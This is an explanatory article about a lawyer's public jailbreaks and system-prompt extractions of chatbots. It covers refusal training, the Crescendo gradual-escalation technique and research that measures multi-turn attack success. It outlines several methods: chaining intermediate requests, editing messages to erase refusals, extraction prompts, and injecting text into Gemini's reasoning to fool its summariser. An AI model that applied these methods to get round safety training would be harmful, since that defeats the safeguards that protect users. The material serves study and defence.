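# Wyatt Walls's jailbreak demonstrations and what they show about chatbot safety training

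## Who Wyatt Walls is and how chatbots are trained to refuse

Wyatt Walls is a technology lawyer who probes AI chatbots and posts the results, mostly as screenshots, on X under the handle @lefthanddraft. Many of the posts show a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Walls has posted jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and other assistants. Walls says many of the Claude jailbreaks rely on gradual escalation, in which the user sends many messages, each going a small step beyond what the model has already said.

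The companies that make these chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or writing malware. Walls's posts are among the better-known informal evidence of how reliably that training works.

### Walls's public role

Walls shares little personal information. On Bluesky, a smaller social network than X, Walls (2025) uses the description "Tech lawyer", jokes about producing plausible nonsense in six-minute increments (the unit in which many lawyers bill), and directs readers to a more active account on X. In February 2025, VentureBeat described Walls as an "AI and law-focused user" in a story about instructions Walls had found in Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Neither description mentions a laboratory or a university. Walls's reputation comes from the posts and from other people confirming what they show.

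The best example of that comes from ChatGPT's memory feature, which has little to do with safety. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described running into the feature by accident when he asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume and it added a sign for Half Moon Bay, a town he had mentioned in earlier conversations. Willison first guessed that ChatGPT was searching old chats for relevant passages. An investigation by Johann Rehberger pointed to a simpler method, in which ChatGPT keeps a written summary of the user's past conversations, updates it often, and inserts it into the model's input at the start of every new chat.

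Walls had shared a prompt that makes ChatGPT print this summary. In outline, it names the summary's sections and asks for their complete text. Willison ran it and got back a long profile: preferred styles of answer, topics of interest with the months in which they came up, a home town, a fondness for pelicans. A final section held usage statistics. It put Willison's average "conversation depth" at 2.5, gave the share of past conversations held with each OpenAI model, and rated 30 of the last 121 messages as good interactions and 9 as bad. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, republished the passage, credit to Walls included. (Willison wrote of first seeing the prompt in a post by Walls, which is not quite the same as saying that Walls invented it.)

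The evidence that the output is real is fairly good, although language models can invent convincing text. The profile contained details that a model could hardly guess, such as the age of Willison's account and the version of the phone app, and it came from an account other than Walls's. Walls was more careful than some readers. In a Bluesky post of 22 May, apparently about the same prompt, Walls warned that it might work only because Walls's chat history was full of talk about extracting system prompts. A day earlier, Walls had doubted that ChatGPT made much use of the statistics.

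### How refusal training works

A chatbot begins as a language model that a company has trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that stage it continues whatever text it receives, dangerous or not. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline harmful or forbidden requests. Developers usually combine it with the training that makes the model helpful, and they do both in two steps.

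The first step in training a chatbot to refuse is supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers. People write example conversations, or edit ones drafted by another model, and the company adjusts the chatbot so that the words of those answers become more probable. Some of the examples are refusals. Others are helpful replies to harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process, because a model trained only on refusals near such words will learn to refuse on the word alone.

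The second step is reinforcement. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human rater picks the better one. Since human ratings are slow and expensive, the company trains another model, the reward model, to predict them. In the standard version the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

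If a refusal scores two points higher than a compliant answer, the formula predicts that raters will choose the refusal about 88% of the time. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model from the first step. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Anthropic's variant, constitutional AI, a model does much of the rating by comparing answers against a written list of principles.

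Training changes billions of numerical weights so that the chatbot is very likely to refuse in conversations resembling the ones in training. No one writes in a rule that a certain request must fail. Even a well-trained model that declines a given request 99 times in 100 will comply for roughly one in every hundred people who ask.

The odds also depend on the rest of the conversation, since the model computes each new word from all the text before it, including its own earlier replies. The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* describes jailbreaks as prompts unlike those covered when the company trained the model to refuse. That is a reasonable account of the general mechanism, but outsiders can rarely check it for a particular jailbreak because companies publish an outline of their training, not the full set of examples.

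Some of the flexibility is deliberate. A model that never reconsidered could not correct its mistaken refusals, which users run into constantly. In *AI #164* (2026), a weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Claude because a good argument usually moves it off a bad refusal. The same issue quotes Walls, who found Claude "very helpful" with getting around an age check after Walls explained the privacy worry behind the request, while OpenAI's models would not go against a regulator's policy. Seth Lazar, whose research group studies how models respond to requests to evade unjust rules, replied that explaining why a rule deserved to be ignored had so far produced even more refusals in the group's experiment, which was not yet adequately validated. Lazar's own experience with Claude, however, matched Walls's.

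A model can't independently check most of what a user tells it. If training lets an honest explanation change the model's answer, a dishonest one can change it too. A developer who prevents this by training the model to ignore all such explanations gets a model that refuses the privacy-minded adult along with everyone else.

### The layers around the model

Like refusal training, a system prompt can stop a request. It is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can set a tone, forbid a subject or turn a general chatbot into a specialised product. Willison (2025) gave the example of a ChatGPT tutoring feature that OpenAI built largely from such instructions, including one to help students work out homework questions instead of giving them the answers. The big advantage of a system prompt over training is that it is quick to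 change, but it works only as well as the model has learned to follow it.

The third layer is the safety classifier, a separate model that checks messages or answers and blocks dangerous ones, regardless of what the chatbot would do. Anthropic described its cybersecurity classifiers after redeploying its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. They sort requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging, with two grades of "dual use" in between. Anthropic sets the boundary cautiously, so the classifiers also block some harmless requests, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The safeguards it lists also include access controls and offline monitoring, which mostly govern who can use a model and what the company notices later.

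The layers fail in different ways. If someone persuades a chatbot to comply, the classifier can still block the exchange because it works separately. A screenshot of a forbidden answer shows that refusal training failed and that no other layer caught the result, but it seldom shows whether a classifier was running on that subject. When a request is blocked and the user sees only a short notice, it is just as hard to tell which layer blocked it.

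### Jailbreaks, extraction and injection

Walls has done three things that people often lump together as "hacking" a chatbot, and only jailbreaking tests refusal training directly.

System prompt extraction means getting a model to print its hidden instructions. The memory prompt that Willison and Schneier shared is an example, or very close to one, since ChatGPT's summary reaches the model in much the same way as a system prompt. Companies differ on whether extraction is a security problem. Anthropic says it does not try to prevent extraction, and it publishes its prompts. Willison (2026) called it the only major lab to do so for its chat products, though Fortune (2025) reported that xAI leaves Grok's open for users to review. OpenAI was more protective of the prompt for o3, one of its reasoning models. Walls extracted a version of that prompt in May 2025 and guessed that the company wanted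 to protect the model's private reasoning or make jailbreaks harder, since knowing the system prompt often helps with jailbreaking.

Text extracted from a chatbot needs checking because the model may have made it up. In 2025 a reporter sent DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, what looked like its model's system prompt and internal settings. DeepSeek replied that the model had hallucinated both and that the case was an ordinary jailbreak, according to a vulnerability notice Cullen (2025) wrote for the CERT Coordination Center. DeepSeek had an interest in saying so, but a single screenshot cannot rule out hallucination. Getting the same wording from separate accounts is better evidence, and confirmation from the company is better still.

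Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model reads for some other purpose. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an order to forward the user's files. If the assistant forwards them, the injection has worked. Willison, who coined the term, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept using it for jailbreaks. Under his definitions, which Maxime reproduces in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text from elsewhere. The US standards agency NIST, however, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection in a taxonomy that the OECD summarises, and an attack typed straight into the chat can count as direct.

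Walls's own example dates from June 2025, after Google had stopped showing users the full written reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and had a smaller model summarise it. Walls got Gemini to write chosen sentences into its reasoning. The smaller model treated those sentences as instructions, and with the right ones it printed the full reasoning instead of a summary. This worked because the summariser could not reliably distinguish Google's instructions from the text it was summarising. The example is unusual because Walls did not have to persuade a model to produce anything dangerous.

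Researchers quoted by Willison (2026) call this weakness "role confusion" and expect defence against injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models genuinely perceive who is speaking. Walls found a small case of it in May 2025, while extracting a copyright notice that Anthropic sometimes adds to users' messages. Claude Opus 4 mistook the notice for something Walls had written.

### What survives of the record

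Walls publishes mostly on X, in short posts with most of the content in attached images. Some of this work can be found second-hand. For example, the Latin Times embedded a post of 23 February 2025 in its report on Grok. Walls's Bluesky posts from May to July 2025 are also mainly captions to screenshots, though a few explain a method or link to text that Walls had put on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some blog posts and news stories also quote Walls in passing.

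Outsiders confirmed two of the extractions. Willison reran the memory prompt, and an xAI cofounder acknowledged the instruction in Grok. The evidence for the jailbreaks, however, is mostly case reports, which are accounts of one conversation. A screenshot may leave out earlier messages, custom instructions or, as Walls pointed out about the memory prompt, a chat history that made the model easier to persuade. A genuine case report shows that a model gave a certain answer at least once. Because it doesn't count failed attempts, it can't be used to calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak produces the forbidden output.

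## What Walls showed, model by model

Walls came closest to explaining the jailbreaks in a thread posted on 7 May 2025 about gradual escalation, the technique behind many of the Claude jailbreaks. Microsoft researchers had described this technique in 2024 and called it Crescendo. Walls wrote that it was "still very effective" against Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Anthropic's newest model, and that the general approach still helped with models such as OpenAI's o3. Walls had also used it against various other models in jailbreaking competitions, often combined with other techniques.

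### Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 (May 2025)

The main idea in the thread is that going from output A to B to C often works when going straight from A to C fails, so when a model refuses, the user looks for an intermediate step.

A harmless example would be a recipe site that has trained its chatbot never to recommend ketchup on pasta. A user chats with it about tomato sauces (A), then asks for a ketchup pasta recipe (C), and the chatbot refuses. The user then asks how people eat pasta around the world (B). The chatbot reasonably describes naporitan, a Japanese dish of spaghetti in ketchup, and explains why people like it. When the user now asks how to make the dish, the recipe follows naturally from what the chatbot has just written, and the chatbot provides it.

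The chance of getting C depends on what comes before the request, so the detour is worthwhile if

$$P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B) > P(C \mid A)$$

where $P(C \mid A)$ is the chance that the model produces C when the user asks for it straight after A. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the direct request works 2% of the time, the request for B works 95% of the time, and the request for C after B works 60% of the time. The detour then succeeds in 57% of conversations. Long chains have a cost, since every extra step gives the model another chance to refuse: ten steps that each work 95% of the time will all work in only about 60% of conversations. In practice the user can reduce that cost by retrying a failed step or choosing a smaller one.

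This makes refusals a normal part of the technique. Most chat apps also let a user edit an earlier message and get a new answer, which removes the refusal from the visible conversation. A screenshot of the last few messages therefore doesn't show how many attempts the user made.

Walls claimed less for o3 than for Sonnet 3.7, and gave no figures for either. The competitions could be better evidence than a post, because an organiser decides what counts as a success, but Walls named no competition or result in the thread. The mix of techniques also makes it hard to tell how much the escalation contributed. Still, the general claim is believable. Two months later, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* that the most advanced models and defences remained susceptible to multi-turn jailbreaks,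 which people can often carry out by hand.

### Claude Opus 4 (May and June 2025)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and by the next day Walls had extracted the copyright reminder, which the model mistook for Walls's own words. The mistake could weaken the reminder, which Anthropic presumably adds to outweigh the user's wishes. A model that believes the user wrote it may treat it like any other user message, and the user can then truthfully say they never asked for it. Walls's post doesn't report anyone using this confusion to get copyrighted text.

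In the conversation Walls posted on 5 June, Opus 4 identified the technique, but this made little difference. Walls posted about it three times in six minutes. The first post quotes the model calling itself "the Buddhist ideal achieved through computational horror". In the second, Walls reported that Opus 4 could recognise that Walls had been using the Crescendo attack "described in the paper". In the third, Walls wrote that the model "very easily accepts it is not an attack", and quoted its reply. Opus 4 accepted that it had ended up with a different position from the one its initial training would suggest, but attributed the change to "reasoned argument" and denied any "trickery".

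Walls didn't name that position in the text of the posts. The line about Buddhism suggests the argument concerned the model's own nature, and nothing in the wording suggests Opus 4 gave dangerous help. The quoted sentence refers to Walls as "they", so it may come from the reasoning Claude can write out before it replies.

It is unclear whether Opus 4 noticed the technique by itself. Walls may have shown the model the paper or asked about it, and matching a conversation to a description is much easier than spotting the pattern halfway through. Either way, Opus 4 identified the technique after it had changed its position.

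Opus 4's explanation of why it changed its mind is weak evidence about the cause. It wrote the explanation as a continuation of a conversation in which it had already expressed a lot of agreement. Saying that it had reasoned its way to the new position fits that conversation better than saying that Walls had fooled it.

But Opus 4 may have been partly right. Every step in Crescendo can be a fair question or a sound point, and people who change their minds over a long discussion don't usually call it trickery. One way to test this would be to give a fresh copy of the model the same premises in a single message, though Walls didn't report doing so. If it came to the same conclusion, the argument was probably strong enough to persuade it. If it refused, the order of the steps and the model's earlier concessions probably mattered more.

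The conversation suggests that teaching a model about Crescendo may not protect it. To resist, the model has to notice the pattern, decide that it is a reason for caution, and then go back on things it has already said. Opus 4 noticed the pattern but was easily talked out of treating it as a reason for caution.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-4o (June and July 2025)

Walls extracted Gemini 2.5 Pro's hidden reasoning, then remarked on 4 June 2025 that Google, unlike OpenAI, had not yet threatened to suspend Walls's account for doing so.

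On 14 July Walls posted instructions that xAI had apparently written for a romantic companion character. They tell the model to play a girlfriend in a codependent relationship who is extremely jealous and expects the user's undivided adoration. They also tell it to be sexually explicit and to take the initiative most of the time. Walls called this a "very dark pattern" and joked that it was xAI's new strategy for selling $30 subscriptions. The model would be doing what its developer asked, so this isn't a jailbreak, but someone who saw only a screenshot of the character's replies could easily mistake them for the result of one.

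The GPT-4o demonstration, posted on 22 July, had no human persuader. Walls connected two models in a loop, started them with "Hi", and let them talk to each other. They ended up in what Walls called the "4o woo slop attractor". "Woo" is slang for vague mysticism, and an attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. Walls wrote that Claude models don't do this, but added that "context is everything" and that Claude might not be able to resist, especially without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering.

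There is good reason to doubt the unqualified version of that claim. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, described an experiment in which many instances of Claude had very open-ended conversations with each other. Fish sorted the conversations by topic and mood and found that basically all of them turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy. The two results may not conflict directly, since a discussion of consciousness need not be mystical, and Fish may have used different model versions or instructions. But Walls's own conversation with Opus 4 in June, with its "Buddhist ideal", also shows that Claude can turn to similar themes when the context leads there.

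### Walls's interpretation

Walls thinks that the usual description of Crescendo is too narrow. The Microsoft researchers call it a jailbreak and an attack, but for Walls the broader lesson is "the power of context across multi-turn convos". Claude, Walls noted, has several other terms for the technique and rarely says "jailbreak". (This may only mean that Claude prefers kinder descriptions of conversations in which it changed its mind.)

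The inventors of Crescendo give a similar account of the mechanism. In an article for the computing association USENIX, they describe adding sentences to a model's context and tracking the probability that its answer would begin with "Sure", which they counted as success, or "I", which they counted as failure. When they removed the sentence that had pushed the model most towards the target output, the success rate remained high. They concluded that the jailbreak depends on the cumulative effect of the conversation, which makes the forbidden output look like a natural continuation.

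Walls and the researchers mostly disagree about the label. "Attack" describes the user's intent, while "context" describes why the model changes its behaviour. A conversation with a chatbot can gradually become strange over an evening without the user planning it, and the GPT-4o loop suggests that this can happen without any user. A company that looks only for hostile users would miss both cases.

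The context can also come from a developer. On 22 May 2025, in what seems to be a reply about a model that had reported someone for wrongdoing, Walls pointed out that its system prompt included an instruction to "narc". The next day Walls wrote that the people who had used this prompt were "kind of asking for it". On this view, it is a mistake to judge a model's character from its behaviour without first checking what it had been told.

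Walls applied the same caution to chatbots that seem human. In the May thread, he advised readers to remember Crescendo whenever they see a long conversation with a chatbot, and linked to research on how anthropomorphic behaviour often takes a few turns to appear. If a chatbot writes in its fortieth message that it is suffering, the idea may have come mostly from the earlier messages. In July 2025, Walls reminded readers that Alan Turing did not equate consciousness with passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

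These remarks could be read as a simple warning against treating AI as a person, which is compatible with Walls's call in February 2026 for a more nuanced view of anthropomorphising AI. Thinking of Claude as something one persuades can be useful, because it predicts Claude's behaviour in a long conversation better than thinking of its refusals as a fixed filter, but that doesn't make Claude's statements about its own inner life reliable.

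### Commentary and later work

Few people have discussed Walls's jailbreaks in any detail. The closest to a commentary is Mowshowitz's *Grok Grok* (2025), a long post about Grok 3 from late February. It covers a line that xAI added to Grok's system prompt around 21 February to stop the model answering one viral question. Mowshowitz referred readers to "the thread from Wyatt" for more examples, almost certainly meaning Walls, who was posting about Grok's instructions in the same few days. Mowshowitz considered the new line a band-aid that failed on even tiny variations of the question. Even when a user asked the exact question the line covered, a very light push got past the refusal.

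That episode is weaker evidence about refusal training than the Claude cases. The refusal came from a hurried instruction in the system prompt, and *Grok Grok* describes the model as trivial to jailbreak in general. Claude was hard enough to jailbreak that Walls often used gradual escalation.

No Walls jailbreak of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 or a later model seems to have attracted comparable discussion outside X. The nearest case is the 2026 exchange in which Claude helped Walls with an age check, but Walls described giving the model a real privacy concern, which is closer to ordinary persuasion than to a jailbreak.

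### How much the case reports prove

Without a count of failed attempts, we can't tell how often Walls's jailbreaks work. Suppose Walls had posted screenshots of ten successful jailbreaks of the same model. They would look the same whether they took 12 attempts or 2,000, but the attack success rate would be 83% in the first case, meaning the model had hardly any defence, and 0.5% in the second.

Even a complete count of Walls's attempts would mainly measure how well the models resist Walls, who is practiced and has entered competitions. Most users would probably succeed less often, at least at first. This difference matters more to a company trying to predict what happens across millions of ordinary conversations than to one worried about a few determined attackers.

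Screenshots also don't show how harmful a forbidden answer was. That depends at least on whether the answer was correct and whether the user could have found the same information with a search engine. Developers are still working out how to judge this consistently. In 2026 Anthropic published what it called an early draft of a framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks, which it had been working on with partners in Glasswing, its software security project.

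The best-documented of Walls's conversations would probably rank low on any such scale. A chatbot that talks like a mystic could still do harm by misleading a user or encouraging someone who is already losing touch with reality. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) describes a very different failure, in which US government investigators got detailed attack plans out of popular chatbots in less than half a day. A model that someone can argue into odd views about itself may still refuse to help with a bomb, because developers train much harder against dangerous help and often add safety classifiers around the model.

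Independent repetition would strengthen the case reports, but a long argument is harder to repeat than an extraction. Willison could check the memory prompt because it was a single message that anyone could paste into ChatGPT. In gradual escalation, the user has to respond to the model's replies, which differ slightly each time. If another person followed Walls's general approach with Opus 4 and failed, it would be hard to tell whether the original result was a fluke or the second person was less persuasive.

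## What controlled studies find about gradual escalation

Several research teams have measured how often gradual escalation works, counting the failed attempts that Walls's posts leave out. Their results mostly support Walls's view that earlier messages change what a model will do. It is less clear that a model gradually becomes more likely to comply as a conversation gets longer.

### The Crescendo study

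Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, drew up 15 tasks a chatbot should decline, ranging from drug recipes and hate speech to misinformation and swearing. They tested their gradual escalation method, Crescendo, by hand on ten of these tasks with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3 and two of Meta's LLaMA models, making at most four attempts per task. When a model refused, they usually edited the message and tried again. Crescendo worked in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model, although in two of those a filter in the Gemini app caught the answer after the model had written it.

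The automated tests better measure how often a single conversation succeeds. GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages, and each of 50 harmful requests got ten separate conversations of up to ten rounds. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of conversations succeeded on average, but 98% of the requests succeeded at least once. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. Someone who posted only the successes against GPT-4 could have shown a screenshot for 49 of the 50 requests, even though almost half the conversations failed.

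GPT-4 also graded the answers, sometimes incorrectly. In some cases it judged that an answer completed the task but marked it as a failure because the content broke safety rules. The researchers added a second GPT-4 grader to catch these errors and checked the highest-scoring answers themselves. Some of the 15 tasks are fairly mild, such as a profane rant about inflation, so a high success rate across all of them is weak evidence of success on serious weapons requests.

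A smaller experiment tested whether the order of the steps matters. The researchers asked LLaMA-2 70b for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of one swear word, and finally for a paragraph "using it". They again treated "Sure" as a sign of compliance and "I" as a sign of refusal.

| Requests in the conversation | Chance of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
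| First, second | 99.99% |
| Second, third | 17.3% |
| First, second, third | 99.9% |
| First, second, third with the word named | under 1% |

Leaving out the harmless first request cut the final request's chance of success from 99.9% to 17.3%. The last row shows that context wasn't enough by itself. The conversation was the same until the final request, but the model almost always refused when that request referred to the swear word directly instead of as "it".

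In the same example, removing the most influential sentence made little difference, and removing other influential sentences gave similar results. The chance of success generally rose as the researchers added sentences from the model's own answer, except when a sentence noted that the word was controversial. These results come from one model and one swear word, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to other requests.

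### What changes inside the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a Microsoft team that includes two of Crescendo's inventors, looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened with "circuit breakers". This defence retrains a model so that its internal activity changes sharply when it processes harmful text, which is meant to interrupt a harmful answer as the model writes it.

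A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, 4,096 in these models, and uses them to choose the next token. The researchers collected these lists for 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful exchanges, each with one question and one answer. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. It correctly classified more than 99% of new examples of the same kind.

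Next they took five successful Crescendo conversations and ran the final, forbidden answer back through the model. They did this first with only the last question in front of it, then with the last two exchanges, and so on up to the full conversation. The words of the answer never changed. For each number of exchanges $k$, they measured

$$h(k) = \frac{\text{answer tokens that the probe labels harmful, given the last } k \text{ exchanges}}{\text{all tokens in the answer}}$$

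As more exchanges were included, the forbidden answer tended to look less harmful, usually with the steepest drop between one exchange and two. With the full conversation included, the answer looked more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones.

This would explain why defences trained on single messages miss Crescendo. Circuit breakers react to activity that resembles the harmful examples in their training, and an answer at the end of an escalating conversation doesn't resemble them. In earlier tests, a variety of unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded against circuit breakers only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against a model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary model.

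The team also pasted each conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The probe's readings were nearly identical, and the jailbreak generally still worked. This counts against the idea that a model complies mainly to stay consistent with its earlier replies, because all the text was in the user's message. It better fits Walls's explanation that the context matters and the number of separate messages may be incidental. The model's replies still had some effect, since hiding them raised the harmful readings in some conversations.

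The researchers acknowledge that the probe may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness. They also ran the five conversations by hand because automated grading didn't always match their definition of success, so the 54.2% is approximate.

### Agreeing to a small request first

Crescendo's inventors compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested this effect and six other principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on.

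The team, most of them linked to the Wharton business school, asked three models how to synthesise six regulated substances. They tested seven principles of persuasion, matching each persuasive prompt with a control prompt that left the persuasion out. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

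The foot-in-the-door condition had the largest effect. The user asked about a related but less sensitive substance, got an answer, and then asked about the real target. Compliance rose from 47% to 83%. This is good evidence that a single easy step can greatly increase compliance, but it doesn't prove that the model complied to stay consistent with its first answer. The easy question also put some relevant chemistry and an example of compliance into the conversation, and the Microsoft results suggest that these might be enough to produce the effect.

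The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. This makes sense because persuasion can't raise a compliance rate that is already near 100% and may have no visible effect on one near zero. But it means the results may not apply to requests that models almost always refuse.

Small differences in wording also mattered a lot. Average compliance with the seven sets of control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although they all asked about the same six substances. In one comparison reported by Penn Today, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the request came from an unknown woman and 66% when it came from "your sister". A jailbreak shown in a screenshot of a long conversation might therefore have worked because of one well-chosen phrase.

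In the team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72%. The smaller rise in 2026 may mean that persuasion works less well on newer models. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study used an easier request, to insult the user.

### Whether more messages help

Most comparisons find that jailbreak attempts succeed more often over a conversation than in a single message. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns and 35% for single messages. *X-Teaming* (2025), which uses several cooperating AI agents to plan and adapt the conversation, reports 96.2% success against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper appeared about a month before Walls wrote that escalation still worked well on that model.

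An attacker with five turns also gets five tries, though. If each try had an independent 35% chance of working, at least one would work in

$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^5 \approx 88\%$$

of conversations. That is slightly more than *AutoAdv*'s 86%, without any gradual persuasion. Real tries aren't independent, since a model that has refused a request once will probably refuse it again, so simple repetition would likely achieve less than 88%. But the gap between 35% and 86% can't by itself show that the conversation wore the model down.

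*M2S* (2025) compares human jailbreakers, who succeeded more than 70% of the time over several turns, with automated single-message attacks, which had success rates in single digits. Some of that gap may reflect the difference between a skilled person and a program rather than the number of turns.

*MultiBreak* (2026) is a fairer test because it uses the same harmful aims in both formats and measures success on the first attempt. The advantage of conversations grows with the number of turns. However, it groups conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which suggests that they had already worked on some model. That would bias the comparison in their favor.

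Because of differences like these, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, doesn't compare published multi-turn success rates with one another. *MT-JailBench* (2026) tries to make attacks comparable by giving each one the same number of turns and retries and the same grading criteria.

Two other studies from 2026 found that most successes came almost immediately. In *PsychJail* (2026), an automated attacker tried 543 harmful requests on each of four models, and its successful attacks took an average of 1.20 to 1.37 turns. The researchers had trained the attacker with a bigger reward for succeeding early, so the result partly reflects that training.

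*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first but complied in the second round, after the attacker gave the request a more respectable purpose. In the other conversations, the models tended to settle into firm refusals by rounds six to ten.

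Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models or estimate a reliable success rate. The three models being tested also did the grading. The attacker had learned from single-message examples and tended to lose track of its goal in long conversations.

Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker pursued the forbidden goal from the first message, and every refusal stayed in the conversation. A Crescendo user starts with something harmless and removes refusals by editing messages. If models tend to continue the pattern of a conversation, they should be more likely to refuse after earlier refusals and to comply after earlier helpful answers. That would make pestering a model less effective than gradual escalation, though none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

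### Human-like behaviour

Walls linked to a study of ordinary, friendly conversations to support the claim that human-like behaviour often takes a few turns to appear. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user hold 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They looked for 14 behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have feelings. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five.

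The fact that a behaviour usually first appears after the first turn is weaker evidence of a build-up than it seems. If the behaviour had a constant 10% chance of appearing in each turn, whatever came before, about three quarters of its first appearances within five turns would still come after the first turn, because four of the five turns do.

Human-like behaviour in one reply made more of it likely in the next, which is a better argument for the influence of context. The effect was strongest for rarer behaviours, such as claims about inner states. Even this could partly reflect the topic, since a conversation about loneliness invites such replies throughout. The study supports Walls's warning about judging a chatbot by its fortieth message, but it didn't measure refusals.

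### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released its own safety results for Opus 4 in May 2025. In one test, an attacker model without safety training tried various known jailbreak techniques on each harmful prompt in a set. At least one technique worked on Opus 4 for 18.21% of the prompts, down from 31.95% for Sonnet 3.7. With extended thinking, the figures fell to 2.24% for Opus 4 and 10.22% for Sonnet 3.7.

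Opus 4 had apparently become better at resisting familiar tricks, but it did no better than older models against "many-shot" jailbreaks. In these, the attacker invents a long conversation in which the assistant repeatedly does harmful things, then asks for one more. On one test Opus 4 complied about 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 3. Many-shot jailbreaks are much less subtle than Crescendo, but both use earlier text to make a harmful answer seem like the natural next step.

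Anthropic also ran thousands of multi-turn conversations and judged Opus 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7. Long conversations, and ones presented as research or education, sometimes led to answers that were "not clearly harmless". In *Claude 4 You* (2025), Mowshowitz was disappointed that the company gave no success rates for these tests. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the assessment, wrote that a skilled enough tester could get Opus 4 to help eagerly with some obviously harmful requests.

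The closest match to what Walls saw comes from Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 4, which usually lasted 32 turns. When Anthropic extended some of them to 100 turns, it found little additional concerning behaviour but a surprising amount of talk about spirituality and gratitude. Walls's conversation, with its "Buddhist ideal", may therefore show a common tendency of Opus 4 in long conversations more than a particular failure of its refusal training.

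Walls also found that Opus 4 could recognise Crescendo and still accept that it wasn't under attack. Meincke and colleagues saw something similar in newer models, whose written reasoning sometimes identified the persuasion and once noted that the user was "trying to butter me up". Persuasion still raised compliance overall. The large improvement from extended thinking suggests that reasoning helps when a single message contains an obvious trick. To find out whether recognition itself protects a model, researchers would need to run the same escalating conversation with and without a warning about the technique and compare how often the model complied.

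## How the labs responded and how later models have held up

No AI company is known to have publicly answered one of Walls's jailbreaks, although one did respond about a system prompt that Walls helped expose. Companies have responded to jailbreaks in general mainly by adding safety classifiers around the model. These work well for a few dangerous subjects but do little about the kind of conversation Walls is known for.

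### Responses to Walls

The clearest response came from xAI. In February 2025, Walls and other users posted a line from Grok 3's system prompt that told the model to ignore sources saying Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the line was real. He blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and said xAI "immediately reverted it" once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

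xAI didn't protect its prompts, so exposing the line wasn't a jailbreak. Babuschkin said he was glad that users could read them. The embarrassment came from what the company had written, which it could fix by deleting a sentence, whereas a weakness in refusal training usually takes more training to fix.

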